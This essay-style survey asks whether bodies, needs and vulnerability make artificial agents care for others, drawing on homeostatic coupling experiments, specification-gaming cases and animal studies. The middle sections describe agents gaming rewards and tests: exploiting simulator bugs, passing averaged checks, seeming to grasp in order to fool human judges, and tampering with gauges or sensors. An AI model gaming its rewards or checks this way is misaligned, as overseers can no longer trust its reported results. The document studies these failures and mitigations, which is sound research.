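In two of the three environments, the target energy is 0, the drive is the square of the energy level, β is 100 and a piece of food adds 0.1 to the agent's energy. An agent at −0.3 that eats moves to −0.2, so its drive falls from 0.09 to 0.04 and it earns 5 points. If it eats when its energy is 0, its drive rises to 0.01 and it loses 1 point. It therefore learns to eat when it needs food and to stop when it doesn't. It can't profit by starving itself before a meal, because it loses at least as many points while its energy falls as it earns by eating afterwards.

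The simplest environment imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh when only one of them had access to it. One agent, the possessor, decides at each step whether to eat or to pass food to its partner, which can do nothing for itself. In the second, the partner is stuck at the left end of a row of five squares and the food is at the right end, so the possessor has to carry food across. In the third, both agents move around a two-dimensional field and either can feed the other. An agent there cannot move if its energy falls below −0.7, and accidents occasionally reduce its energy to that level.

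Yoshida and Man compared four conditions, with 20 runs of each:

- The agent regulates only its own energy.
- It also observes its partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy.
- It can't observe its partner's energy, but its partner's drive counts as part of its own. They call this affective empathy, and it is a form of homeostatic coupling.
- It has both the observation and the coupling.

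With coupling, the possessor's total drive is

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

where *w* is the weight on the partner's drive. They set it to 0.5.

### When it pays to feed a partner

The food-sharing environment is simple enough to work out by hand. Each agent is either fed or hungry. Yoshida and Man define the drive as −ln *P*, where *P* is how desirable a state is, and set *P* to 0.95 for being fed and 0.05 for being hungry. The drive is therefore about 0.05 when an agent is fed and 3.0 when it is hungry, a difference of 2.94. A fed agent that doesn't eat has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step.

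Suppose the possessor is fed and the partner is hungry. If the possessor eats, neither drive changes. If it passes the food, the partner's drive falls by 2.94, while its own has a 10% chance of rising by 2.94, an expected rise of 0.294. Over one step, passing is better than eating if

$$w \times 2.94 > 0.1 \times 2.94$$

which means that *w* must be greater than 0.1. At the weight of 0.5 that the study used, passing reduces the total drive by an expected 1.47 − 0.29 = 1.18. At a weight of 0 it raises the drive by 0.29, so an agent that cares only about its own energy should always eat, however much it knows about its partner.

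The weight also determines who eats first when both are hungry. At 0.5, the possessor reduces its total drive by 2.94 if it eats and by 1.47 if it passes, so over one step it does better to feed itself. At any weight above 1, it would do better to feed its partner and go hungry.

The trained agents behaved much as this calculation suggests. Without coupling, they rarely passed food, whether or not they could see the partner's state. A partner that starts out fed and gets no food lasts only about 20 steps on average before the run ends. With coupling, the possessor learned to keep both agents going for much longer. If it couldn't see the partner's state, it passed food very often, apparently as a precaution. If it could, it was more likely to pass food when the partner was hungry.

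The same division appeared in the other two environments. In one run on the field, an agent collected food for a partner that could no longer move and got it moving again.

These comparisons come closer to the ideal test than the robot experiments do. The ability to see a partner's energy is in effect an extra sensor, a small change to the body, whereas coupling changes the reward function. The sensor alone didn't make the agents help, but it let them direct their help better once the reward function gave them a reason to help.

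Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found the same pattern with a simpler controller that plans ahead but was specified by hand instead of trained. In an 18-step task, the coupled agent fetched food, carried it along a corridor and passed it to its partner at step 9. It finished with 0.605 energy, compared with 0.745 for an uncoupled agent, but its partner finished with 0.27 instead of 0.02. When Sanyal disabled only the coupling, the agent stopped helping. It also stopped when the coupling received an incorrect value for the partner's energy.

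Sanyal acknowledges that an uncoupled agent of this design could not have learned to help its partner, because the partner's state could affect the agent's score only through coupling. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents had slightly more freedom. They could have learned to use information about the partner if it had helped them regulate their own energy, but it could not do so in the food-sharing environment.

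### Reading another agent's need

In the experiments so far, the program gave the coupled agent its partner's true energy level. Animals have to infer such things from how others look and sound. Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an "expression" of five numbers, computed from its energy by a fixed network with random weights. Both agents had the same network.

The possessor has access to its own energy and expression, so it can train a decoder to infer the energy from the expression. It then applies the decoder to its partner's expression to estimate the partner's energy. The results for the row of five squares are the number of steps both agents survived, averaged over 20 runs. Where the table gives two numbers, the researchers tried showing the agent either the raw expression or the decoded energy.

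| Possessor's condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the partner, no coupling | 356 and 342 | 368 and 295 |
| Coupled, no separate observation | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Coupled and observes the partner | 2,625 and 2,812 | 1,125 and 1,182 |

Energy falls by 0.003 per step in this environment, and the run ends if either agent's energy reaches −1. A partner that starts at 0 and gets no food therefore lasts about 333 steps. Runs with uncoupled agents lasted around 350 steps, so these agents were essentially letting their partners starve.

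Surprisingly, an untrained decoder, whose answers are arbitrary, also lengthened survival when the agents were coupled. Yoshida and Man did not see this in the food-sharing environment and suspect it is related to energy being continuous here. The effect may arise because even an arbitrary decoder's answers vary with the partner's energy, so acting on them sometimes leads to feeding the partner. The results with untrained decoders varied a lot, with a 95% confidence interval of 1,628 ± 795 for agents that had only the coupling.

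This experiment gives the best reason so far to think that a similar body helps. The agent's own body provides training examples, because whenever the agent is hungry it can observe what hunger looks like. But Yoshida and Man built in the similarity by giving both agents the same expression network. A household robot whose motors get quieter as its battery runs down could learn from its own case that silence means need, and then mistake a person's groans for a sign of good health.

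Designers could avoid this mistake by training the decoder on recordings of people, but then the robot wouldn't need a body like ours. Either way, the decoder gives the robot only knowledge. The uncoupled agents also had trained decoders, yet they let their partners starve.

### What the coupling result depends on

Putting the coupled drive into the formula for reward makes it clearer what the coupling does:

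$$r = \beta\,\Delta_{\text{possessor}} + \beta w\,\Delta_{\text{partner}}$$

Each Δ is the reduction in that agent's drive, and the second term is a bonus for making the partner better off. Yoshida and Man wrote this term into the reward function themselves, and in 2024 they called it "hypothetical". If they had set *w* to −0.5, an agent with the same body would have been rewarded when its partner went hungry.

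Sanyal argues that coupling differs from a bonus for the partner's welfare, because in that controller the partner's distress changes the agent's own internal state before the planner scores any action. This difference is real, and it might matter in an agent with a richer inner life. But in Yoshida and Man's agents the two are mathematically the same, and a program without a body could have the same bonus.

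The experiments also can't show whether vulnerability makes agents more caring, because none compared a vulnerable agent with an invulnerable one. In the first two environments, a hungry possessor can act as well as a fed one until the run ends. Low energy stops an agent from moving only on the field. The experiments do show that having to keep itself fed is not enough to make an agent help others.

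Someone who thinks that vulnerability leads to care can fairly answer that these agents had almost no selfish reason to help. They had no reputations, and in the first two environments the partner could never return a favour. In the field environment the partner could, and because both agents used the same policy, if they learned to rescue, they would have rescued each other. But each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and learning discounted a reward 200 steps away to 13% of the value of an immediate one, so the prospect of being rescued later had little influence on what the agents learned.

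The agents shared one danger, because the run ended for both if either starved. But the reward depended only on changes in drive, so an agent with its energy near the target lost almost no reward when the run ended. An agent that valued its own future might have fed its partner to keep the run going. These experiments neither produced nor ruled out this kind of care, in which helping a partner is a means to the agent's own survival.

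Helping also took little energy. In the row of five squares, delivering food and returning for more takes about ten steps, and one piece of food replaces the energy an agent uses in 33 steps, so the possessor could feed both agents without much hardship. When food is less plentiful, coupling may not be enough. In Sanyal's corridor, the agent helped its partner at a weight of 0.25 when the agents used little energy, but when their needs were greater, it did not rescue its partner at any weight tested, up to 1.

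Finally, these agents respond to only one need. A robot coupled to people's hunger would have no reason to help someone who had broken a hip but wasn't hungry. Its designers would have to decide which other needs to include, how the robot should detect them, and how much weight to give each person in the house.

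## Robots and simulated bodies that exploit their physics

Yoshida and Man's coupled agents behaved much as their designers intended, but many other agents have earned high scores in ways that nobody wanted. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give that name to behaviour that meets an objective as written but defeats its purpose. A student who copies a classmate's homework does the same thing, earning marks for right answers without the learning the teacher wanted.

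Agents with bodies have exploited simulator errors, mechanical possibilities the designer overlooked, and the sensor or person supplying the score. Training on a real robot removes only the simulator errors.

### Errors in the simulator

The best-known case is a 2020 OpenAI study in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders scored by staying out of sight and the seekers by finding them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. When the hiders locked the ramps in place, the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, jumped onto the box and rode it across the floor to the hiders' shelter. This "surfing" worked because the simulator let an agent apply a force to itself even when it wasn't touching the ground. The hiders also exploited an error in the simulator, pushing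 a ramp into a corner at the right angle to force it through the wall and out of the game.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells this case as one of 26 from across machine learning, most of them newly documented by the researchers involved. It is a sequel to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, which shows how old the problem is. In the 1990s Karl Sims bred simulated creatures to swim, and some twitched small body parts very quickly. The way the program rounded these fast movements gave the creatures free energy, and they shot through the water.

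In a later project, bodies evolved to exploit an error in the simulator. The simulator saved computing time by using larger time steps for creatures with fewer cells. Creatures shrank to a few cells, sank slightly into the ground between steps, and got pushed upwards when the program corrected the overlap. These pushes let them vibrate across the floor.

Some newer simulators are neural networks trained to imitate a world, and agents exploit their errors too. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that trained inside a learned copy of the video game Doom. It found ways of moving that made the monsters' fireballs fizzle out, which doesn't work in the real game.

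### Loopholes that real mechanics allow

In 2017, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over instead. If the blocks are the same height, the red block's bottom face is as high when the block lies upside down on the table as when it is stacked on the blue one. Flipping therefore gets the same reward as stacking and is far easier. The flip didn't rely on a flaw in the simulated physics, and a real arm could do the same. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the reward should also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the two blocks to line up.

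A physical robot had already done something similar. *Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, 2004) describes running a learning algorithm on board a small Lego robot. According to the usual account, the robot could turn left, turn right or go forward, and earned reward for staying on a track, whether or not it made progress. It alternated left and right turns, which moved it backwards along a straight section, instead of following the track around a curve.

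Sims had a similar problem when he bred creatures to move over land. He scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping for legs or snakelike movement. Instead, they grew tall and rigid and fell over, which moved them a short distance quickly.

These cases are history, but the problem isn't. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid 1.91 metres tall and found several new examples. When told to stand still, the robot crept forward. Its reward for matching the commanded speed was

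$$r = e^{-v^2/\sigma^2}$$

where *v* is the difference between its speed and the command, and σ was 0.5 metres per second. At a drift of 0.2 metres per second the robot still earned e^(−0.16), or 85% of the maximum. At 0.05 it earned 99%. For a two-legged body, stepping slightly forward can be easier than balancing on the spot, so even a small advantage in balance was worth more than the reward it lost. Bora added a cost proportional to speed, and the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

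The same humanoid also walked with its waist twisted to the 45-degree limit in every step after Bora removed the penalty for turning the waist. Bora had removed it because it came from settings for a robot that turns at the hips. The twisted robot did better than the corrected version on the logged measures, with a reward of 27.4 against 25.7 and falls in 2.8% of cases against 5.3%, so nobody could have noticed the problem from the scores alone.

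### Sensors and judges

Designers who struggle to write a reward can ask people to judge the behaviour instead. In another 2017 experiment, people watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the one that looked closer to grasping an object. A program learned a reward from their choices, and the hand, trained on that reward, learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding it. The judges saw the scene from only one angle, so they could not easily tell how far away the hand was. The researchers fixed this by adding visual depth cues.

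Clips in which the hand happened to overlap the object presumably looked a little better, so people preferred them, and training made such movements more common. The agent needn't have known that anyone was watching, so this wasn't necessarily deception.

An automatic test can be just as easy to pass. Bora wanted the humanoid to stand on one leg, and gave it a reference motion to copy. The training program made the task harder whenever the robot's average joint error was below 0.25 radians. The robot kept both feet on the floor, and its lifting hip missed the target by 59 degrees, or about 1.03 radians. But the program averaged the error over ten joints and the whole motion. If one joint misses by 1.03 radians for 30% of the time, it adds only

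$$\frac{1.03 \times 0.3}{10} \approx 0.03 \text{ radians}$$

to the average. The logged average was 0.06 to 0.07, so the robot passed every check. If the other joints had been perfect, the hip could have missed by more than a full turn and still passed. A rule against falling didn't help, because a robot with both feet on the floor doesn't fall.

The robot's body was part of the cause. In the reference pose, its centre of mass was 21 centimetres to the side of its standing foot, so it could not hold the pose without toppling. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, starting conditions and exploration, but none produced a real one-legged stance. Changing the motion worked. With the standing leg tilted by 20 degrees, the centre of mass was nearly over the foot, and the robot could keep the other foot off the ground when the program fed the corrected motion directly to its joints.

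### What training on a real robot changes

In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a small four-legged robot modelled on a simulated "ant" that researchers often use to test learning algorithms. In early experiments, policies trained in their simulator earned high rewards by shaking the feet very rapidly, which made the simulated ant slide forward. The real robot could not reproduce this gait. The researchers adjusted how the simulator handled contact with the ground until shaking no longer moved the body.

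Lupu and colleagues took ten policies that ranged from slow to fast in the improved simulator and ran them on the robot without further training. All ten walked in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation was only sixth fastest on the robot. A designer who picks the highest-scoring policy may therefore be picking one that benefits from the simulator's remaining errors.

The robot could also learn to walk in about an hour without a simulator. A gait that relied on false physics would not have moved the real robot. Learning on the real machine also exposed the agent to things the simulator left out. Walking wore holes in the robot's feet, and dust from the wooden floor changed their grip.

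But a person still chose the reward, which was for moving in a set direction. An overhead camera measured this movement by tracking one marker on the robot's body and another on the floor. If a robot like this could drag the floor marker backwards, the camera might record progress the robot hadn't made. Lupu and colleagues don't report anything like this, and it seems hard for a robot with eight joints and a short cable to game a reward for real progress. This kind of cheating would be much harder to rule out for a household robot that can reach its own cameras.

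Real physics can add loopholes. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a physical circuit that would oscillate steadily 25,000 times a second. They left out the capacitors that normally set the timing. One circuit got a nearly perfect score but did not oscillate steadily on its own. It had become a radio, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby computers. The test sampled the output for only two thousandths of a second, so the signals looked stable. A simulation of the circuit would probably not have included the other computers in the room.

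### An ant with a faulty sensor

How far a bad reward can outweigh a good one is easiest to see with numbers. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, used the simulated ant on which the Open Ant is based. Its normal reward consists mainly of its forward speed and a bonus for a healthy posture, minus penalties for effort and for contact forces. They added a fault modelled on real legged robots, whose motion sensors can overload when the feet hit the ground hard and report too high a speed. If *F* is the total contact force and *v* the forward speed, the faulty reward is

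$$r = r_{\text{normal}} + 10F \quad \text{when } F > 400 \text{ and } v > 3.5$$

and the normal reward otherwise.

The smallest possible bonus is therefore 10 × 400 = 4,000 in a single step. At the minimum speed, running earns about 3.5 per step, so an ant that landed hard only once in every 1,100 steps would still get more reward from the fault than from its speed. The usual penalty for contact forces works a bit like pain, since it reduces the reward for hard landings, but a bonus this large would easily outweigh it.

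Opryshko and colleagues trained one set of ants on the faulty reward and another on the normal one, using the same simulated body and learning algorithm. They then scored both sets without the bonus, and the ants trained on the faulty reward did worse at the intended task. The researchers suspect that trying to repeat earlier hard landings is a brittle strategy that doesn't lead to a stable gait. In the notation of the ideal test, this comparison changes *R* and keeps *B* and *L* the same, although the data also change because the ants move differently.

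They also tested a safeguard that checks any experience bringing an unexpected reward. The program trains two copies of the agent for a while, one with that experience and one without. It scores both by what the agent has learned to value so far, and discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower. The agent first learns what to value from random movements, which rarely trigger the fault. Ants with this safeguard did about as well as those trained on the normal reward, though training took three times as long.

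Surprisingly, a simpler approach often worked too. The researchers trained a program to predict the reward from the random movements, then froze it and trained the agent on its predictions. On average, the ant did as well this way as when it was trained on the normal reward. But in one of ten runs, the ant learned to exploit errors in the frozen predictor. Its predicted score rose far above anything an ant could earn, while its actual running collapsed.

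### What the body contributes to a shortcut

An agent can learn to exploit a shortcut if its body makes the shortcut possible and its reward favors it. Tall creatures could gain speed by falling over, which a snake-shaped one could not have done. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid whose trials normally ended if its torso dropped too low. When researchers removed that rule and searched for varied ways of moving, it fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, hardly using its feet. A six-legged robot in an earlier experiment flipped onto its back for a similar reason. Softer feet might have kept the ant's landings below the threshold of 400 that triggered the bonus. Under the normal reward, though, the ant had no reason to stamp, even with the same hard feet.

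The agent also has to find the shortcut. Opryshko and colleagues gave a simulated arm a hidden bonus for holding its tip in one small region for 15 steps in a row. Random movement almost never earned it. The arm found the bonus when its ordinary task happened to put the target inside that region, and it pursued the bonus afterwards. A better learner may find more shortcuts, so Krakovna and colleagues think that specifying the task correctly becomes more important as algorithms improve.

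These cases refute only the claim that any body is enough, as does the case of robot B, which learned to roll away from people who fell. Few people hold that claim. Supporters of vulnerable bodies can fairly object that the simulated ant can't be hurt, has no needs, and has never had to get along with anyone, so it isn't evidence about how a fragile robot raised among people would turn out. The twisted humanoid gives this objection some support, because a person who walked that way would soon get a sore back and straighten up.

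Still, vulnerability would remove a shortcut only if the agent lost more by taking it than it gained. Suppose the ant's first hard landing destroyed it. Learning algorithms usually count later rewards for less, and if each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, running at a speed of 3.5 forever is worth

$$\frac{3.5}{1 - 0.99} = 350$$

in speed reward. A single fatal landing is worth at least 4,000. An ant trained this way would do better to destroy itself, so making the body fragile would not be enough unless the designer also corrected the reward or made survival count for much more.

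A social life doesn't clearly solve the problem either. The hide-and-seek agents had teammates and opponents, and competition led them to new tactics, including the exploits. The robot hand was trained on human approval and learned to look as if it had done the task. These are very limited forms of social life, with no friendships or reputations. People who lived with a robot for years would catch many tricks that a judge watching short clips would miss, but the robot would also have many more chances to learn what they fail to notice.

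### Whether an agent could game its own needs

Human drug use suggests that it is too optimistic to think bodily needs are harder to game than a score. A robot that gets points for a block by flipping it still can't run on a battery that only appears to be full. But opioids can relieve pain without healing the injury, and some stimulants suppress hunger without providing food. Some people keep using these drugs until they die, even though they have vulnerable bodies, innate drives and usually families.

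A body gives a learner only signals of its needs, and those signals can be wrong. Suppose a robot is rewarded for moving its charge towards 80%. Its charge is down to 40%, and it discovers that pressing on a loose wire makes the gauge read 80. It earns 40 points at once. Charging properly would earn the same 40 points but take an hour, so the robot has reason to prefer the wire. If the gauge then stays at 80, the robot gets no penalty or sign of low charge before its battery runs out.

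A homeostatic reward has the advantage of limiting how much an agent can gain by exploiting it. The ant could collect its bonus repeatedly, but the robot can't gain anything more once the gauge reads 80. Similarly, Yoshida and Man's agents couldn't gain by starving themselves before a meal. Designers could also use several signals, such as the gauge, the voltage and the wheel speed, so that faking one would not be enough. Most animals feed themselves successfully using many overlapping signals of this kind.

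Dharna and colleagues describe a case that closely resembles drug use, though it happened in a computer game and not in a body. An agent playing the dungeon game NetHack had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. It reached a success rate of 40%, much better than earlier methods, without leaving the first level. It had learned to kill and eat a yellow mold, which makes the player's character hallucinate, so that nearby monsters keep changing their appearance. When one of them looked like the Oracle, the program recorded a success. The comparison with drugs is imperfect because the hallucination made the scoring program record false successes but didn't relieve any need of the agent's.

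In another test by Opryshko and colleagues, a simulated agent earns reward for watered tomatoes but can also step into a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. An ordinary learner uses the bucket and neglects the plants. The safeguard prevented this only when the researchers gave it an accurate model of the garden, which let it compare the two futures by the real state of the tomatoes.

Many people avoid heroin for a similar reason. They expect it would feel good but would also make them neglect people they love, and they judge that future by what they care about now. An agent that can judge futures this way has some protection against gaming its own needs, and the safeguard achieves a crude version of this without requiring a body. But the safeguard only protects what the agent already values. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a racing boat in a video game that learned to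 circle and collect bonus targets instead of finishing the course. If the agent's estimate of reward already includes the targets, the safeguard will let it keep circling.

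## Comparisons between animal species

Opryshko and colleagues could train identical simulated ants on different rewards. Researchers can't do exactly this with animals, but they can compare species that evolved nearly the same body and very different social lives, as well as species with very different bodies whose members help each other in similar ways. People have also raised chimpanzees and wolves by hand, giving them something like a human upbringing without human drives.

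Finding similar values in species with similar bodies would prove little, because species also differ in their brains, food, predators and selection history. It would be more informative to find different values in species with similar bodies, since something besides the body's shape and needs would have to account for part of the difference, even if we couldn't tell what.

### Two kinds of vole

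Prairie voles and meadow voles are closely related rodents that look much alike. After mating, a male prairie vole usually stays with the female, huddles against her and attacks strangers. Meadow voles live alone and mate with several partners. Prairie voles have many more receptors for the hormone vasopressin than meadow voles do in the ventral pallidum, which is part of the brain's reward system.

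In *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species* (2004), Lim, Wang and colleagues used a virus to carry the prairie vole's gene for these receptors into the brains of adult male meadow voles. Eleven males then had about three times the usual level of receptors in the ventral pallidum, close to the level in prairie voles. Another 11 received an unrelated bacterial gene. The injection missed its target in nine more, which served as a second control group.

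Each male spent 24 hours with a female, then had three hours to choose between her and an unfamiliar female, each tethered in her own chamber. All 11 treated males huddled more with their partner, compared with 12 of 20 control males. If the treated males had only had the controls' 60% chance of preferring their partner, the probability of all 11 doing so would have been

$$0.6^{11} \approx 0.004$$

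The preference disappeared when the researchers gave the males a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor. This suggests that the gene worked by linking one particular female to a reward circuit the voles already had. Conversely, male prairie voles with fewer vasopressin receptors in the ventral pallidum are worse at forming a preference for a partner, according to *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a 2026 review.

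This experiment is probably the closest that animal research has come to the ideal test, although it changed the reward system and not the rest of the body. The treated voles had the same legs and fur as before, needed the same food, could be hurt in the same ways, and had grown up as meadow voles. A supporter of embodiment could still call the new receptors a bodily change, since the brain is part of the body.

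The treated males became like prairie voles in only some respects. When Lim and colleagues put six males from each group with pups, the treated males approached sooner and stayed closer, but they didn't retrieve the pups any sooner or lick or groom them more. Huddling with one female also doesn't show that a male cares how she is doing.

Churchland's account of how mammals came to care for others gives an important role to a related hormone, oxytocin. For decades, drug experiments suggested that prairie voles needed oxytocin to bond. In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) disabled the gene for the oxytocin receptor in three separate lines of voles. After a week with a partner, males and females from all three lines still huddled more with that partner than with a stranger. Mothers without the receptor also raised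 pups, though they weaned fewer and the pups weighed less.

Froemke (2026), in *But What Behavior?*, objects that a huddling test measures only a small part of bonding. He cites a follow-up in which voles without the oxytocin receptor had no clear preference for their partners after six hours together, when normal voles already have one. Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, found that females without the receptor did prefer their partners after six hours. These females had been less sociable than normal when they first met a male, while males without the receptor were more sociable than normal with an unfamiliar female. The receptor therefore seems to affect how voles start a relationship, but they can form one without it. An engineer copying attachment from animals would probably have to copy several overlapping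 mechanisms.

### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos, our two closest living relatives, make a similar pair. Their ancestors split around two million years ago, according to the University of Minnesota's *belligerent bonobos*. Their bodies are still much alike, and *Great Ape Childhoods* (2025) describes both as having long childhoods with a lot of support from their mothers, in groups with several adults of each sex. But males dominate chimpanzee groups, while female bonobos often outrank males.

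Chimpanzees and bonobos differ most in how often they kill members of their own species. Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014) collected records from 18 chimpanzee and 4 bonobo communities for *Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies*. Over a combined 426 years of observing chimpanzees, researchers had seen or inferred 99 killings and suspected another 53. Over 92 years of observing bonobos, they suspected only one. Males made up 92% of the chimpanzee attackers, and in attacks between communities the attackers typically outnumbered the defenders by eight to one.

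These figures hide a large difference among chimpanzees. Wilson and colleagues estimated a coefficient, β, for each population compared with bonobos, and in their model the killing rate is *e*^β times the bonobo rate:

$$e^{3.4} \approx 30 \text{ (eastern chimpanzees)}, \qquad e^{0.65} \approx 1.9 \text{ (western chimpanzees)}$$

The ratios are rough because bonobo killings are rare, and the difference between western chimpanzees and bonobos was not statistically significant. Still, eastern chimpanzees killed about 16 times as often as western ones, a much bigger gap than the one between western chimpanzees and bonobos. Among chimpanzee communities, killings increased with the number of males and population density. The researchers found no clear effect of human disturbance, such as feeding the animals or clearing forest.

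Growing up together does not prevent killing either. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) describes a group at Ngogo in Uganda that stayed together for the first two decades of research. Two clusters began avoiding each other in 2015, and by 2018 they were separate groups, with 83 chimpanzees in the Western group and 107 in the Central group. From then until 2024, researchers documented seven lethal attacks by Western chimpanzees on Central adult males and 17 on infants. Some of the victims were former companions. A common objection to the only earlier report of such a split was that people had fed those chimpanzees, but nobody had ever fed the ones at Ngogo. Their cooperation looks like the conditional care that shared needs can produce, since it ended once the group split.

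It would be too simple to call bonobos peaceful. Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, followed 12 male bonobos in three communities for 2,047 hours, and 14 male chimpanzees in two communities for 7,309 hours. They counted chases and charges as well as physical attacks. Dividing their totals by the hours of observation gives these rates:

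| Aggressive acts per 1,000 hours | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| Between males | 207 | 59 |
| By males against females | 8 | 29 |
| By females against males | 40 | 2 |
| All | 255 | 89 |

Aggression was 2.8 times as frequent among the bonobos as among the chimpanzees, and the difference was about the same when only physical contact was counted. In both species, males that made more physical attacks mated more often. But male chimpanzees had allies in 13.2% of their attacks, compared with 1.0% for bonobos. Mouginot and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may fight less often because a fight that draws in allies can be deadly. Brian Hare, an anthropologist who thinks natural selection made bonobos less aggressive, told The New York Times (2024) that parts of his theory need refinement but that the main difference remains, which is that chimpanzees kill each other and bonobos don't.

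Other populations give different results. Male chimpanzees at Kalinzu in Uganda make more physical attacks than male bonobos at Wamba in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,243 aggressive acts in 22 zoo groups and found no overall difference between the species. Zoo animals don't have to compete with gorillas or search for scarce fruit. Female bonobos attacked males more than female chimpanzees did, and aggression varied a lot between groups of the same species.

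Chimpanzees and bonobos show that very similar bodies can support very different ways of treating others. The cause of the difference is less clear. *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos* describes one theory, in which bonobos' steadier food supply lets females stay together, choose gentler males and form coalitions against violent ones. Females targeted males in 85% of the female coalitions reported in the Max Planck Society's *Female bonobos keep males in check with solidarity* (2025). A male bonobo may therefore leave females alone because he is less inclined to attack them or because they would retaliate. This distinction would matter for a household robot, since an elderly owner usually can't call on a group for protection.

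### Whether chimpanzees are generous

Experiments in which one chimpanzee can benefit another have had conflicting results. In 2005 Joan Silk and colleagues let 18 chimpanzees at two research centres choose between an option that fed only themselves and one that gave them the same amount but also fed a chimpanzee next door. They chose the generous option about as often when the neighbouring enclosure was empty as when it was occupied, so they seemed indifferent to whether the other animal ate.

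In a 2011 study, Victoria Horner and colleagues had seven female chimpanzees exchange tokens of two colours for food. One colour earned food for the chooser alone, and the other earned food for both her and a partner. The researchers wrapped the food in noisy paper so that the chooser would notice when her partner got some. All seven favoured the colour that fed both, though less so when a partner spat at them or begged persistently.

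Felix Warneken and colleagues had already tested a different kind of help in 2007. At a sanctuary in Uganda, 36 chimpanzees watched a person they hardly knew reach through the bars for a stick. Many handed it over, whether or not they got a reward. In another test, chimpanzees released a chain, which let a fellow chimpanzee into a room with food.

Studies may disagree about whether chimpanzees help others partly because the tasks draw attention to different things. A chimpanzee that can see its own food may not think much about its neighbour's, whereas a person stretching for a stick obviously needs help. But in 2016 Claudio Tennie and colleagues argued that some apparent helping is a by-product of chimpanzees' interest in the apparatus. They gave chimpanzees a peg whose release would either deliver food to a neighbour or block it, and the animals were about as likely to release it in both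 cases.

Chimpanzees gave up nothing by choosing the generous option in the food tests, and very little by handing over a stick. Even the favourable results are therefore weak evidence of whether a chimpanzee would give up something it wanted. Differences between bodies can't explain the conflicting results, since every animal in these studies was a chimpanzee.

### Infanticide

Infanticide in mammals is hard to reconcile with the view that vulnerability leads to care, because every adult that kills an infant was once small and dependent on its mother's milk. In 2014 Dieter Lukas and Elise Huchard surveyed 260 mammal species and found reports of males killing infants in 119. Males in some of the other species may also kill infants without anyone having observed it.

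Infanticide was most common in species where a few males monopolise breeding and females can conceive at any time of year. A male in such a species often stays in charge only briefly. A mother who loses her infant can usually conceive again sooner, so a male who kills another male's offspring may have more of his own. The males need not know this. Infanticide varies with a species' breeding system, and among species with equally vulnerable bodies, some commit it and others don't.

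Bonobos have no confirmed cases of infanticide. One explanation is that a female bonobo is sexually receptive for long periods and gives unclear signs of ovulation, so males can't tell which infants are theirs. Gareta García, Fornof and colleagues (2026), in *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos*, describe the nearest thing to an exception. In August 2024, four females and a male attacked a mother from another group, and she was separated from her 52-day-old daughter. An adolescent male swung the infant about and dropped her. His mother, Chapman, then picked up the infant, held her against her own belly and twice moved the infant's head towards a nipple, but probably had little or no milk. The infant died the next day, and Chapman carried the body for two more days.

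Gareta García and colleagues don't consider this a typical infanticide, because nobody seemed to be trying to kill the infant. They interpret Chapman's behaviour as a kind of adoption, although she had also taken part in the attack on the infant's mother. If they are right, Chapman could treat an infant tenderly without showing any concern for the mother who could have fed it.

### Chimpanzees raised as children

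In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a seven-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her for nine months with their ten-month-old son, Donald. They dressed, fed and tested the two in the same way. At first Gua was better than Donald at using a spoon and obeying spoken requests. After a scolding, she would offer a kiss to make up. But she never learned to speak, and Donald began to copy the bark she made for food.

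Another couple, Keith and Catherine Hayes, raised a chimpanzee called Viki from soon after birth until she died at about seven. After years of training, she could say about four words. When she sorted photographs into people and animals, she put her own photograph with the people and the one of her chimpanzee father with the animals.

Of the three, Lucy was raised by humans for the longest. The psychotherapist Maurice Temerlin and his wife Jane took her home in 1964, when she was a few days old, and kept her for over a decade. She learned to make tea and use signs from American Sign Language. When Jane was upset, Lucy would put an arm around her or groom her. She also lied to a researcher who found her droppings on the floor and asked whose they were, signing the name of a student before admitting they were her own. As an adult she was too strong and destructive for the house, and in 1977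 the Temerlins sent her to the Gambia to learn to live in the wild.

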